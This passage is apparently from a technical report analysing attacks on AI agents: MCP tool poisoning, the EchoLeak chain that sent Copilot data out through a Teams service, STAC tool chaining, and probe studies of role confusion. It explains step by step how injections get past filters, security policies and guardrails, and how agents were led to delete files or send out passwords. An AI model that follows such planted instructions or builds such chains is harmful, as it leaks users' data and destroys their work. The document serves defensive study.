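An operator can defend against a tool description that changes after approval by pinning the version, which means installing one exact release and not accepting another without review. This works well for a server that runs on the operator's own computer, but the operator also has to approve security fixes and so gets them later.

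Pinning is less effective if the server runs on the publisher's computers, because the operator can't fix its version. In Ox's survey, 67% of MCP servers ran this way, though it is unclear whether this is a share of all the servers or only the flagged ones. The client can still store each approved description and block the tool if the text changes. Huang and colleagues recommend a rule of this kind, under which a publisher has to register a tool again to change its description. But the tool's code could still change without the description changing.

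Pinning also works only if the first version was safe. Ox found that 82% of malicious components were malicious in the first version it observed. Pinning those would preserve the attack. Unless Ox missed some earlier, clean versions, pinning could have protected early users from at most the other 18%.

When a tool description changes, the client can show the operator the old and new text. Servers can notify clients when their list of tools changes, and the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires them to state how long a client may treat a list as fresh, according to the project's changelog. The same revision forbids servers from varying the list between connections. But a malicious server can break these rules or change a description without sending a notice, so the client has to check the descriptions for changes each time it fetches the list.

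Someone also has to read the comparison, and frequent harmless changes would gradually make an operator less attentive, just as frequent memory approvals would. Huang and colleagues saw a similar problem in the approval prompts of Claude Desktop and Cline, which include every argument of a tool call but may require the user to scroll sideways to see them all.

### Signed publishers

Huang and colleagues also recommend that publishers sign their tool definitions cryptographically, so that the client can check who issued a definition and whether anyone has altered it. *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)* is a proposed security layer for MCP, meant to stop tool poisoning and definitions that change after approval. It combines verified definitions with rules about what each tool may access.

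A signature would stop an impostor from passing off a server as a well-known company's, and would stop an intruder without the signing key from altering the description undetected. But, as with signed memories, a signature doesn't show that the content is safe or accurate, so a malicious publisher can sign a poisoned description or a misleading advertisement.

Operators often can't tell who published an MCP server, so they can't even choose which publishers to trust. Ox Security could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. Marketplaces don't reliably screen out malicious servers either. Ox Security says nine of the 11 marketplaces it tested accepted a malicious server without review, and only GitHub's registry blocked it.

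### Checks on the server side

In MCPTox, the harm always came through a legitimate tool, so the tool's server can help prevent it. If the example agent's messaging server accepts only addresses on a fixed list, a poisoned time-zone description can't redirect a message to a stranger, even if it misleads the model.

Hao and Tan tested this approach on servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency. They removed instructions from the tool descriptions, added lists of permitted destinations, made the servers check sensitive arguments and improved the logs. The changes took an average of 27 lines of code per server and fixed all 29 problems that an automated code check had found.

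Hardening had mixed results with running agents. Successful attacks fell from 12 of 36 runs to none for email, and from 27 to 18 for cryptocurrency, but rose from three to nine for documents. With so few runs, that rise could be chance, but there is no sign that hardening helped there. A clean code check therefore doesn't prove that a server is safe, and operators should also test attacks on the running agent.

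The method worked in a smaller test, where the check covered the right argument. Hao and Tan hid an attacker's destination in an image. Before hardening, the agent sent its message to the attacker in all five runs. Afterwards, it still sent a message every time, but never to the attacker. A fixed list is practical for a team's chat channels, but much less so for an assistant that regularly has to write to new people.

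### What the protocol requires

In protocol specifications, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, uses "should" for its main tool safeguards. A human should always be able to deny a tool call, and applications should show which tools the model can use. The general principles in the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) used stronger language, stating that the harness must obtain the user's explicit consent before any tool call. They also state that users should understand what a tool does before authorising it, and that descriptions of a tool's behaviour should be treated as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

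According to Huang and colleagues, the specification doesn't require clients to check tool descriptions for planted instructions, and five of the seven clients they tested did no such checking. Asking the user to approve each call also gives limited protection, because the malicious tool works without being called. The user sees only a request to use the ordinary messaging tool, and can catch the attack only by noticing the wrong address.

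MCP servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. A client might then skip the approval prompt for a tool labeled read-only. In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol project stresses that these labels are hints, because a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. Clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. In practice, according to the project, most clients trust any server that is installed. The project advises developers to rely on network controls and sandboxes for guarantees. These can block a message to an unknown server whichever tool description prompted it, but they can't detect a wrong recipient if the message goes to a permitted address.

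## Chains in which no single step is at fault: EchoLeak and STAC

In some attacks, each step looks acceptable and the harm comes from how the steps connect. These attacks have no obvious faulty part that a security team can delete, as it could a poisoned tool description. In EchoLeak (2025), a stranger's email passed through several parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot and caused it to leak a company's data. In STAC (2025), an agent carries out a series of ordinary-looking requests that are harmful in combination.

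### EchoLeak: from an email to an outgoing request

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chats, and a model answers using whatever the search returns. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot send out data from its context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the same chain step by step.

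The email had no effect until Copilot's search returned it. The researchers didn't know how that search worked, so they wrote a long email with sections on several common workplace topics, and the search returned it for questions on various subjects. Its text then entered the model's context alongside internal documents. The hidden instructions led the model to include an image in its answer, with sensitive information from the context in the image's web address.

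A web address can contain extra text after the name of the site, and a browser that requests an image from that address sends the text to the server. Browsers load images automatically, so the data left the company as soon as the answer appeared on the screen, even if there was no image at the address.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though the victim does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Copilot scanned emails in the background, which makes the attack sound more automatic than the two technical accounts do.

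Microsoft had placed controls along this route, and the table shows how the data got past each one. The second column is inferred from how each part behaved.

| Part of the system | What its design took for granted | Control | How the data got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Text from the mailbox can sit beside internal files | A classifier that screens for prompt injection | The email read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned AI |
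| Model | The classifier has caught any hostile instructions | Copilot cites the sources of its answers | The email told its reader not to refer to it |
| Answer filter | Outside links appear in the usual notation | Removal of outside links and images | The formatting language has a second notation, which the filter missed |
| Browser | Sites on Microsoft's approved list won't pass data on | A content security policy, which lists the sites that images may come from | The list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses |
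| Teams service | A request from Copilot's page is for something the user wants to see | None described | The service requested the attacker's address, with the data in it |

The answer filter had a bug, since both notations are standard. But by itself, the bug only let an outside link remain in an answer. The Teams service was built to fetch web page previews, which is harmless unless someone has hidden company secrets in the address. Each part was reasonably safe as long as the parts before it worked as expected.

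### Why four controls were not much safer than one

According to Ravia's account, the researchers got past the four controls in the table one at a time, keeping each solution while they worked on the next. Multiplying the controls' failure rates would therefore be misleading. If each control stopped 90% of attacks and they failed independently, an attack would succeed one time in 10,000, but that figure applies only to an attacker who has to get past all four in a single blind attempt.

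Their first complete chain produced a link that the victim had to click. They replaced the link with an image, but the content security policy blocked it. They then found a SharePoint service on the approved list that would forward the request, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Using a Teams service instead removed that requirement. When an attacker can test each step separately, the difficulty of building the chain is roughly the sum of the steps' difficulties rather than their product. According to Goldman, the project took about three months, including reverse-engineering Copilot.

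### Severity, repair and known use

The flaw has the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The public record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, contains two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3, which counts as critical, and the US standards institute NIST gave it 7.5. One reason for the difference is that Microsoft scored the flaw as affecting resources beyond the vulnerable component, while NIST did not. Microsoft's choice seems more accurate here, since the data came from mailboxes and files and left through Teams. (Microsoft also counted a small risk to the integrity of data, where NIST counted none.)

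Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025, then found further problems in May. It completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published the attack on June 11. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for such a repair. He said it took that long partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

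No one has reported any criminal use of EchoLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's advisory said the same, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the public record. Victims would have been unlikely to notice an attack, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that none occurred. Microsoft ran both Copilot and Teams and could have looked for suspicious requests, but it didn't explain in its statement to Goldman how it knew that customers were unaffected.

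Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use. They also write that no real-world breach through prompt injection had been confirmed before EchoLeak, though on the available evidence EchoLeak wasn't a breach either.

The discoverers give conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a shorter Q&A page, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced such options, which might explain the discrepancy. Such a setting would be effective, but Copilot could then no longer summarise emails from customers and suppliers, which make up much of what employees want summarised.

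### Which link to cut

Ravia classifies EchoLeak as an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. Aim sells a guardrail meant to detect such violations. The term describes what was wrong with the email more precisely than "prompt injection" does, because an email from outside the company may legitimately contain requests, but it should not determine what Copilot does with internal files.

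Reddy and Gujral recommend marking external text in the context, improving filters, adding access rules based on where content came from, and tightening the content security policy. Marking the text is the weakest of these because a model can still follow instructions in marked text. It is better to place strict controls on outgoing requests. An attacker can phrase an instruction in an email in endless ways, but a page may load images only from a finite list of sites, and engineers can check whether any of them forwards requests elsewhere.

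Microsoft seems to accept much of this argument. Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking" of known methods of extracting data among its defences, and Microsoft advises developers to expect some injections to succeed. But this blocking leaves unknown methods open. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another chain of three flaws in Copilot. The Next Web reports that it could expose emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The link contained a hidden request to Copilot, and the data left through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which made the outside request much as the Teams service had. Bing was already on the approved list that Ravia published in 2025.

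According to TechRadar, the three flaws could do little harm separately, so a team that ranks bugs by the damage each could do alone may leave all three at the bottom of its list. This makes chains hard to rate, and the scores for SearchLeak also differed. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports a score of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, although Microsoft labelled the flaw critical.

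Other companies' products have leaked data too. Willison's blog collection *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes automatically loaded images as a common way to get data out of chatbots. Its examples include a 2025 attack on Google's Antigravity, in which a poisoned web page led the coding agent to collect credentials and send them out.

### STAC: harmless requests that add up

EchoLeak depended on an outsider's text reaching a place it shouldn't have. *STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) describes Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, in which the attacker is the agent's user. This could be an insider, someone who has taken over an employee's account, or one of several people who share an agent. The attacker knows the agent's tools and data but not its weights or system prompt, and can't change the tools or their results. Because the agent might refuse a direct request for something harmful,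 the attacker breaks the task into innocent-looking steps.

In one example, the attacker wants to destroy a patent application and makes three requests:

| Request | Tool call | Copies left afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compress the document to save space | Compress one file | Original and archive |
| Delete the original, since the archive contains everything | Delete one file | Archive |
| Delete all archives, because the disk is nearly full | Delete every file of one type | None |

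A guardrail that checks each tool call by itself computes f(aₜ), where aₜ is the call at step t, and either allows or blocks the call. Suppose a second user has kept the original document and wants to clear out old archives. This user's request produces exactly the same call as the attacker's third request, so f must return the same result for both. The guardrail therefore either lets the attacker destroy the document or stops the second user from clearing out the archives.

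Improving f won't help, because the two cases differ only in the state of the files, which isn't in the call. To tell them apart, a check would have to compute f(aₜ, sₜ), where sₜ is the state before the call, and the record of that state would have to include the fact that one of the archives holds the only copy of the document.

The attacker's intentions don't matter to this argument. An honest but forgetful user could make the same three requests and lose the same document.

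### How often STAC worked

Li and colleagues used language models to generate 483 attacks of this kind in simulated settings such as banking, travel and office work. One model planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last was harmful, then ran the calls to make sure they worked. A second model wrote a plausible request for each of the early calls. The agent under test received these requests and calls as a finished conversation in which it appeared to have made the early calls itself. A model playing the attacker then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call.

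Across the eight models tested, the attack succeeded an average of 80.0% of the time on the first of those turns and 91.2% of the time by the third. The final rates ranged from 77.8% for Magistral Small, which sometimes could not complete the task, to 95.0% for GPT-4.1 mini. Agents openly refused less than 4% of the time.

The 91.2% figure needs qualification. On the 390 cases set in the four most complex environments, STAC succeeded 95.1% of the time, but a single request for the final step, without the invented history, still succeeded 72.8% of the time. The history may account for much of the 22-point difference, but STAC also had up to three turns, while the single request had one. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that human checks and a different judge are still needed.

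The attackers in the simulations also knew everything about the environment. In a smaller test with real MCP servers for files and web browsing, the attacker saw only the tool descriptions and had to discover the rest. The success rate fell to 35.5%. When the attacker improvised without a prepared chain, it was 12.5%. The test had only 32 tasks, so these rates represent about 11 successes and 4. This supports the claim that planning a chain helps, but the test is too small to show by how much.

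There is some evidence that attackers have used similar methods outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of an espionage campaign in which the attackers split their work into small tasks that looked harmless.

### What the defence prompt achieved

The STAC researchers wrote a defence prompt that tells the agent to consider the entire conversation before each tool call, list everyone the call could affect, and refuse if the harms outweigh the benefits. With GPT-4.1, the prompt lowered the attack's success rate on the first turn from 87.4% to 58.6%. After two more turns, the rate was back up to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without any defence, so the prompt mostly delayed the attack.

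ToolShield, which gives the agent safety rules drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments, stayed effective for longer. The attack success rate with it was still 68.5% on the first turn and 78.1% on the third. A company would also need a supply of relevant past attacks to use it.

The attacker model did worse when the researchers showed it the exact defence prompt and told it to get around it. Its final success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the defence. It started arguing with the prompt, for example by calling the task hypothetical, which made the agent suspicious. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that STAC's strength comes from the sequence of tool calls rather than clever wording. That is plausible, but the result also reflects the attacker model's poor tactics. A competent human attacker could read the defence prompt and carry on as before.

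### AgentLAB: longer attacks on newer models

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 644 test cases in 28 environments, with attacks of up to 20 turns. In two of the five attack types, the attacker is the user. Intent hijacking gradually persuades the agent to do something harmful, and tool chaining adapts STAC. In the other three, the attacker controls content that the agent reads. Objective drifting slowly changes the agent's priorities, for instance from low prices to a certain brand. Task injection adds a harmful task through plausible intermediate steps, and memory poisoning plants false memories. The table gives the success rates, with the maximum number of turns in brackets.

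| Model | Intent hijacking (7) | Tool chaining (20) | Objective drifting (15) | Task injection (5) | Memory poisoning (12) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 15.8% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
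| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 38.8% |

(The paper also gives GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9%, but its five rates average 60.2%.)

Tool chaining was the most successful attack on every model. No task injection succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nearly three quarters of the tool chains did. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that detect a harmful task when someone argues for it, but not when it arrives in harmless pieces. The number of turns probably matters too. Tool chaining had almost three times as many turns as intent hijacking, and in the attacks where the researchers varied the turn limit, success rose with more turns.

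Splitting an attack into steps can also help an outsider. A single planted message got GPT-5.1 to perform the harmful task 2.1% of the time, while injections spread over several turns succeeded 21.5% of the time. Tests that use only one planted message can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. Claude resisted both versions, and Gemini's results hardly changed.

Jiang and colleagues tried two simple defences against tool chaining. A safety reminder in the system prompt lowered the attack success rate against Claude from 73.3% to 57.9%, and Llama Guard, a classifier that screens prompts, lowered it to 46.7%. Llama Guard also lowered the rate against GPT-5.1 from 94.6% to 48.6%. A classifier shouldn't be able to stop so many attacks if every request in the chain looks harmless, so some of AgentLAB's requests must have looked suspicious, or the classifier must have been blocking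 a lot of harmless requests too. The comparison of defences covers only attack success, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Both studies used models released before 2026. Developers have since made models much better at resisting planted commands, but that won't necessarily help a model recognize when its own user's requests are harmful in combination.

### Borrowed authority and accumulated meaning

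The sender of the EchoLeak email had no permission to read the company's internal data. But Copilot could read whatever the employee could, the browser could contact Microsoft's services, and the Teams service could contact the attacker's server. Each component acted as a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example, and gave the sender the use of its permissions. A record of where each value came from would have shown that an outsider had chosen where to send internal data.

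Such a record would reveal little in STAC, because the requests come from the user's account and the user has permission to compress and delete files. The meaning of each new call depends on everything that has happened before it. EchoLeak could finish within one answer, while the patent application is safe until the third request. Checking who chose the destination is necessary to defend against borrowed authority, but defending against accumulated meaning requires predicting the state that a call would leave behind.

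### Agents that read other agents' output

Chains can also run from one agent to another. If the example agent opens a pull request and a second agent reviews it, a sentence copied from a stranger's issue reaches the reviewer under the first agent's name. *SoK: A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors* (Shiqi Yang, Wenting Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on running agents, uses the term "Viral Agent Loop" for the extreme case, in which planted text makes an agent repeat the text in its own output, so that it spreads without any flaw in the code. The survey also cites a 2026 formal analysis by Ji and colleagues, which describes how a component with few privileges can use ordinary language to get a more privileged one to run a tool. The survey doesn't measure how fast such attacks would spread. That depends on how many new agents each compromised agent compromises, which is the number of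 agents that read its output times the probability that a reader obeys and repeats the text. A success rate that looks low for a single agent may be too high for a network of them. With 50 readers and a probability of 3%, each compromised agent would compromise 1.5 others on average, so the attack would keep growing until it ran out of new readers.

### Checking whole sequences

If single calls don't contain enough information to reveal an attack, a monitor can examine the whole sequence. Li and colleagues know of no earlier study that tested multi-turn attacks against such monitors, which might inspect logs or compare the system's state before and after. They treat their own defence prompts, which make the agent consider the full history, as a rough substitute. The prompts' poor results are discouraging, but the agent doing the checking was also the one the attacker was talking to. A separate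 monitor that saw only the tool calls and their effects would be harder for an attacker to persuade, although it would also miss honest explanations for the calls.

False alarms are a bigger problem for sequences than for single calls because there are many more combinations to check. A session with 200 tool calls contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of calls. If a monitor wrongly flags one item in 10,000, checking single calls produces a false alarm about once in 50 such sessions, while checking every pair produces about two per session, and people will soon stop reading them. The patent attack needed three calls, and a session of this length contains 1.3 million groups of three.

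A practical monitor must therefore look for a few specific patterns, such as reading a private file and later sending a message outside the company. (Rules against giving one agent both abilities prevent this pattern altogether.) Even this pattern is common in legitimate work. The example agent might read a private build log and then write to an outside supplier about the error. The monitor could check the message for text from the log, but it would miss the leak if the agent paraphrased. An attacker can also spread the steps over several sessions, so the monitor must keep records longer, which again increases the number of combinations.

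Checking the state avoids some of this. A monitor can protect the patent application by detecting that the next call would remove the last copy of a document, without having to recognise the pattern of compressing and deleting. This works even if the earlier steps happened a month ago. However, the monitor needs a record of what each archive contains, and it will raise an alarm whenever someone deliberately deletes a file for good.

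For deletions, the operator can make those alarms unnecessary by keeping deleted files for 30 days in a place the agent can't reach. The agent can then work without interruption, and the owner of the patent application has a month to notice it is missing. Payments and messages are harder to take back, so it makes sense to reserve interruptions for those.

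## How models judge who is speaking: the role confusion experiments

Many of the planted commands described so far reached the model under a role tag that should have given them little authority. Developers train models to rank text by its tag, but a model can learn to rely instead on something that usually accompanies the tag, such as a writing style, and the running system never checks that learned assumption.

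### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared AI applications to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. They ranked the system role highest, followed by user and then tool. OpenAI later put the developer role between system and user. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer tells the model not to give away answers, the user asks for just the answer, and a model that follows the hierarchy offers a hint instead.

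Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that the i-th role's instructions allow, starting with the system role. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A lower role can rule out more responses, but it can't allow one that a higher role has ruled out. However, this rule only resolves conflicts between instructions. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to send an email, a response that does both follows every instruction, so the rule, read literally, permits it. Under OpenAI's plainer, stricter account, the model ignores malicious instructions in tool results.

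Early versions of this training gave limited protection. After testing GPT-4o mini, Johann Rehberger concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

In Guo and colleagues' newer method, each training task contains a high-priority instruction that a short program can check, such as to answer only "yes" or "no". An attacker model writes a lower-priority message meant to make the model being trained break that instruction, and refines it through trial and error. The model being trained earns a reward when its response passes the check. After this training, GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. Human testers who could keep refining their attacks still got the model to violate the instruction hierarchy in 11.7% of tasks, down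 from 36.2%. Those tasks were simpler than an agent's work, so the rate for agents could differ.

A model can earn most of the reward by refusing anything that resembles an attack, so the researchers included tasks that penalise needless refusals. Without those tasks, average robustness rose slightly, to 95.7%, but the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

### Two cues that usually agree

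Ordinary training data offers another shortcut. Text under the user tag tends to consist of questions and requests, while text under the reasoning tag, where many recent models work through a problem before answering, tends to read like notes to oneself. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that such data teaches models to trust text by its role, even when nobody designed it to, because the data repeatedly shows system instructions being obeyed.

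But if tag and style always agree in the training data, a model that identifies the speaker by tag makes the same predictions as one that goes by style, so training doesn't favor the first. The two models differ only on text whose style doesn't match its tag. A planted command is an example, because the harness tags it as a tool result but the attacker writes it to sound like a user.

### Building a probe for roles

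To find out which cue models use, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained linear probes on models' activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each possible answer. For a token with activations h, the probability it assigns to role r is

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

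where the weights wᵣ and the constant bᵣ come from training, and the sum runs over all the roles. The roles were system, user, reasoning, assistant (the model's answer) and tool.

To build the probe's training data, the researchers took 250 passages from collections of pre-training text and made five copies of each, with a different tag around each copy. This gave them 1,250 sequences per model. The words were the same in all five copies, so the probe could succeed only by detecting the tag's effect on the activations. If they had used real conversations, the probe could have learned to recognise styles instead. Where a model's format placed some copies later in the context, the researchers added filler to the others to even out the positions.

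The probe's output for the reasoning role will be called the reasoning score here, and its output for the user role the user score. (Ye and colleagues call them "CoTness", after chain of thought, and "Userness".)

### Three tests on one conversation

The researchers applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes that they had with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model. With the correct tags in place, the average reasoning score was 85% for the model's reasoning, 5% for its answers and 3% for the user's text. This was expected, and it showed that a probe trained on web text also works on dialogue.

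They then deleted all the tags. The reasoning still scored 83%, although the probe had learned only the effect of tags and its scores should have become uninformative. Finally, they put the entire conversation inside user tags, as though a user had pasted it in. The reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 conversations and four models, but this time they moved the users' messages into tool tags, where a planted command would appear.

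| Model | User score, correct tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags had some effect, since the tool score was at most 5.3% under the correct tags, but style influenced the probe far more. The researchers call this "role confusion", meaning that text imitating a role takes on that role's authority.

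Position was the stronger cue for system text. When the researchers removed the tags from conversations and shuffled the turns, the first tokens scored close to 100% as system text in gpt-oss-20b, and the score declined over later tokens. A real system prompt, correctly tagged but inserted at the hundredth token, scored about 5%. System prompts normally come first, so position is another cue that usually matches the tag but can conflict with it when somebody moves the text.

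### Text that imitates the model's own reasoning

A model's reasoning is useful only if the model relies on it later. Ye and colleagues therefore tested whether an outsider's text could gain the same trust by imitating that reasoning. They tested six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. On their own or with standard jailbreaks, the requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. With imitation reasoning added to the user's message, they succeeded more than 80% of the time against the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and 17% to 52% of the time against the three GPT-5 models.

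The quality of the argument made little difference. Imitations with absurd reasons for complying worked 60% of the time, and those with plausible reasons worked 63% of the time. If the model had been weighing the reasons as an outsider's argument, the absurd ones should have worked much less often.

When the researchers had another model reword the imitations, keeping each argument but removing the stylistic features typical of the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These figures seem to be averages over the six models, although one table in the paper gives the same two figures for gpt-oss-20b alone. In gpt-oss-20b, the average reasoning score of the planted text fell from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, less than the imitations did before rewording.

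Across all 626 attempts on that model, the success rate rose from 9% in the band with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the highest. Half the attempts used the original text and half the reworded version, so this trend partly reflects the same difference between the two versions.

### A thousand trials with an agent

The agent experiment is closer to an ordinary indirect injection. An agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send out a file of passwords and keys. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some versions attributed the command to the user, some to a tool or the assistant, and some to nobody.

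Over 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the band with the lowest user scores and 70% in the band with the highest. The scores came from activations before the agent began its response. Labels that named the user tended to produce the highest scores, so the model's judgment of who was speaking depended partly on the attacker's labels.

Those labels might have been more persuasive regardless of their effect on the user score. To check, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that included both the user score and the role each version claimed. Among versions that claimed the same role, a higher user score still predicted success. The coefficient on the score was 6.01 (standard error 1.30), so a score ten percentage points higher went with odds of success about e^0.6, or 1.8, times as high.

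### From a representation to a cause

Ye and colleagues conclude that role confusion is the mechanism behind prompt injection. The three tests don't establish this by themselves, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a token's activations are the sum of a part t that reflects the tag and a part s that reflects the style. The probe's total for a role is then

w · (t + s) = w · t + w · s

In training, the style component s was the same for every copy of a passage, so the probe learned weights w that respond to the tag component t. But nothing in training pushed w · s towards zero. A high reasoning score under user tags therefore shows that style moves the activations strongly in the direction the probe measures. The true tag may still affect the activations, and the model may not use this direction when it decides what to do. A second probe, trained on text whose style and tag disagree,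 might recover the tag quite well. If it did, the remedy would be to train the model to use the tag information it already has.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the scores predict behaviour. The rewording experiment is their strongest evidence because they changed the style themselves and the success rate fell. But rewording changes many things at once, so the fall in the reasoning score may not be what lowered the success rate. They don't report a more direct experiment, which would leave the text alone, shift the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model obeyed more often.

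Ye and colleagues' results also show that role confusion isn't enough for an attack to succeed. In gpt-oss-120b, users' messages still had a user score of 85% when placed in tool tags, yet ordinary planted commands got at most 2% of agents running that model to send out the file. Ye and colleagues would explain this as memorisation, meaning that the model recognises a familiar attack. They acknowledge only two ways to resist an injection, memorising attacks and identifying roles. But a model could also check whether an action serves the user's request, and refuse to upload a password file while writing a summary, no matter who seemed to be asking.

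A model can also recognize the risk of an injection and fail to defend against it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite a study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model stated the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. Judging more accurately who is speaking might not help in these cases, because the model had already recognized the risk.

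Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI also compared five internal signals on newer Qwen and Gemma models. The table gives each signal's AUROC for distinguishing attacks from harmless inputs, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal and model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role probe, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Role probe, Gemma | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention measure, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
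| Attention measure, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, as role confusion predicts. But the attention measure, which tracks how far the model's attention shifts away from the trusted instruction, outperformed the probe on successful attacks with both models. Perhaps an attack's success depends mostly on how much the model draws on the planted text as it starts to respond, and misjudging the role is only one cause of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ye and colleagues, since Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to system text instead of user text.

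Probes also sometimes succeed by detecting irrelevant features, such as input length. Ye and colleagues checked for this in a separate set of 160 conflicts between system and user instructions. The balance of system and user scores predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for length alone. They report no such check for the agent trials, where the regression controlled only for the claimed role.

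### Which models the evidence covers

Ye and colleagues could probe only open-weight models, and they chose four with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Most of the detailed results, including all 1,000 agent trials, come from gpt-oss-20b, which may be an unusually clear case. In an informal account of the work, Ye and colleagues write that a linear probe could separate user text from the assistant's answers in every model they tested, but could separate reasoning in fewer of them, and that it worked especially well for all roles in gpt-oss-20b.

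The evidence for closed models such as GPT-5 is only behavioural. The imitated reasoning worked on them in late 2025, and rewording it lowered the success rate, as role confusion would. Willison (2026) read the paper as confirming that models can't distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. That fairly summarises the failures in the four probed models, but it goes too far if it means that no model could learn the distinction.

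According to the informal account, closed frontier models now mostly resist the imitation. Ye and colleagues think these models do so by treating as suspect any text that doesn't sound like their own thinking, sometimes including their real reasoning. The researchers consider this a safety problem in itself, because reasoning that a model may disregard is a less reliable guide to what it will do. The concern is reasonable, but they offer no measurements of it, and only the developers could examine the activations to see whether role confusion has decreased.

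### Can training remove the shortcut?

Training a model to follow the hierarchy doesn't necessarily remove role confusion. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b this way, and it still showed the effect clearly. The newer training by Guo and colleagues uses attacks that adapt as the model improves, which should make memorising particular wordings less useful. The model also improved against kinds of attack that weren't in its training. But it could have improved because it recognises roles better or because it learned more attacks, and Guo and colleagues didn't probe it to find out which.

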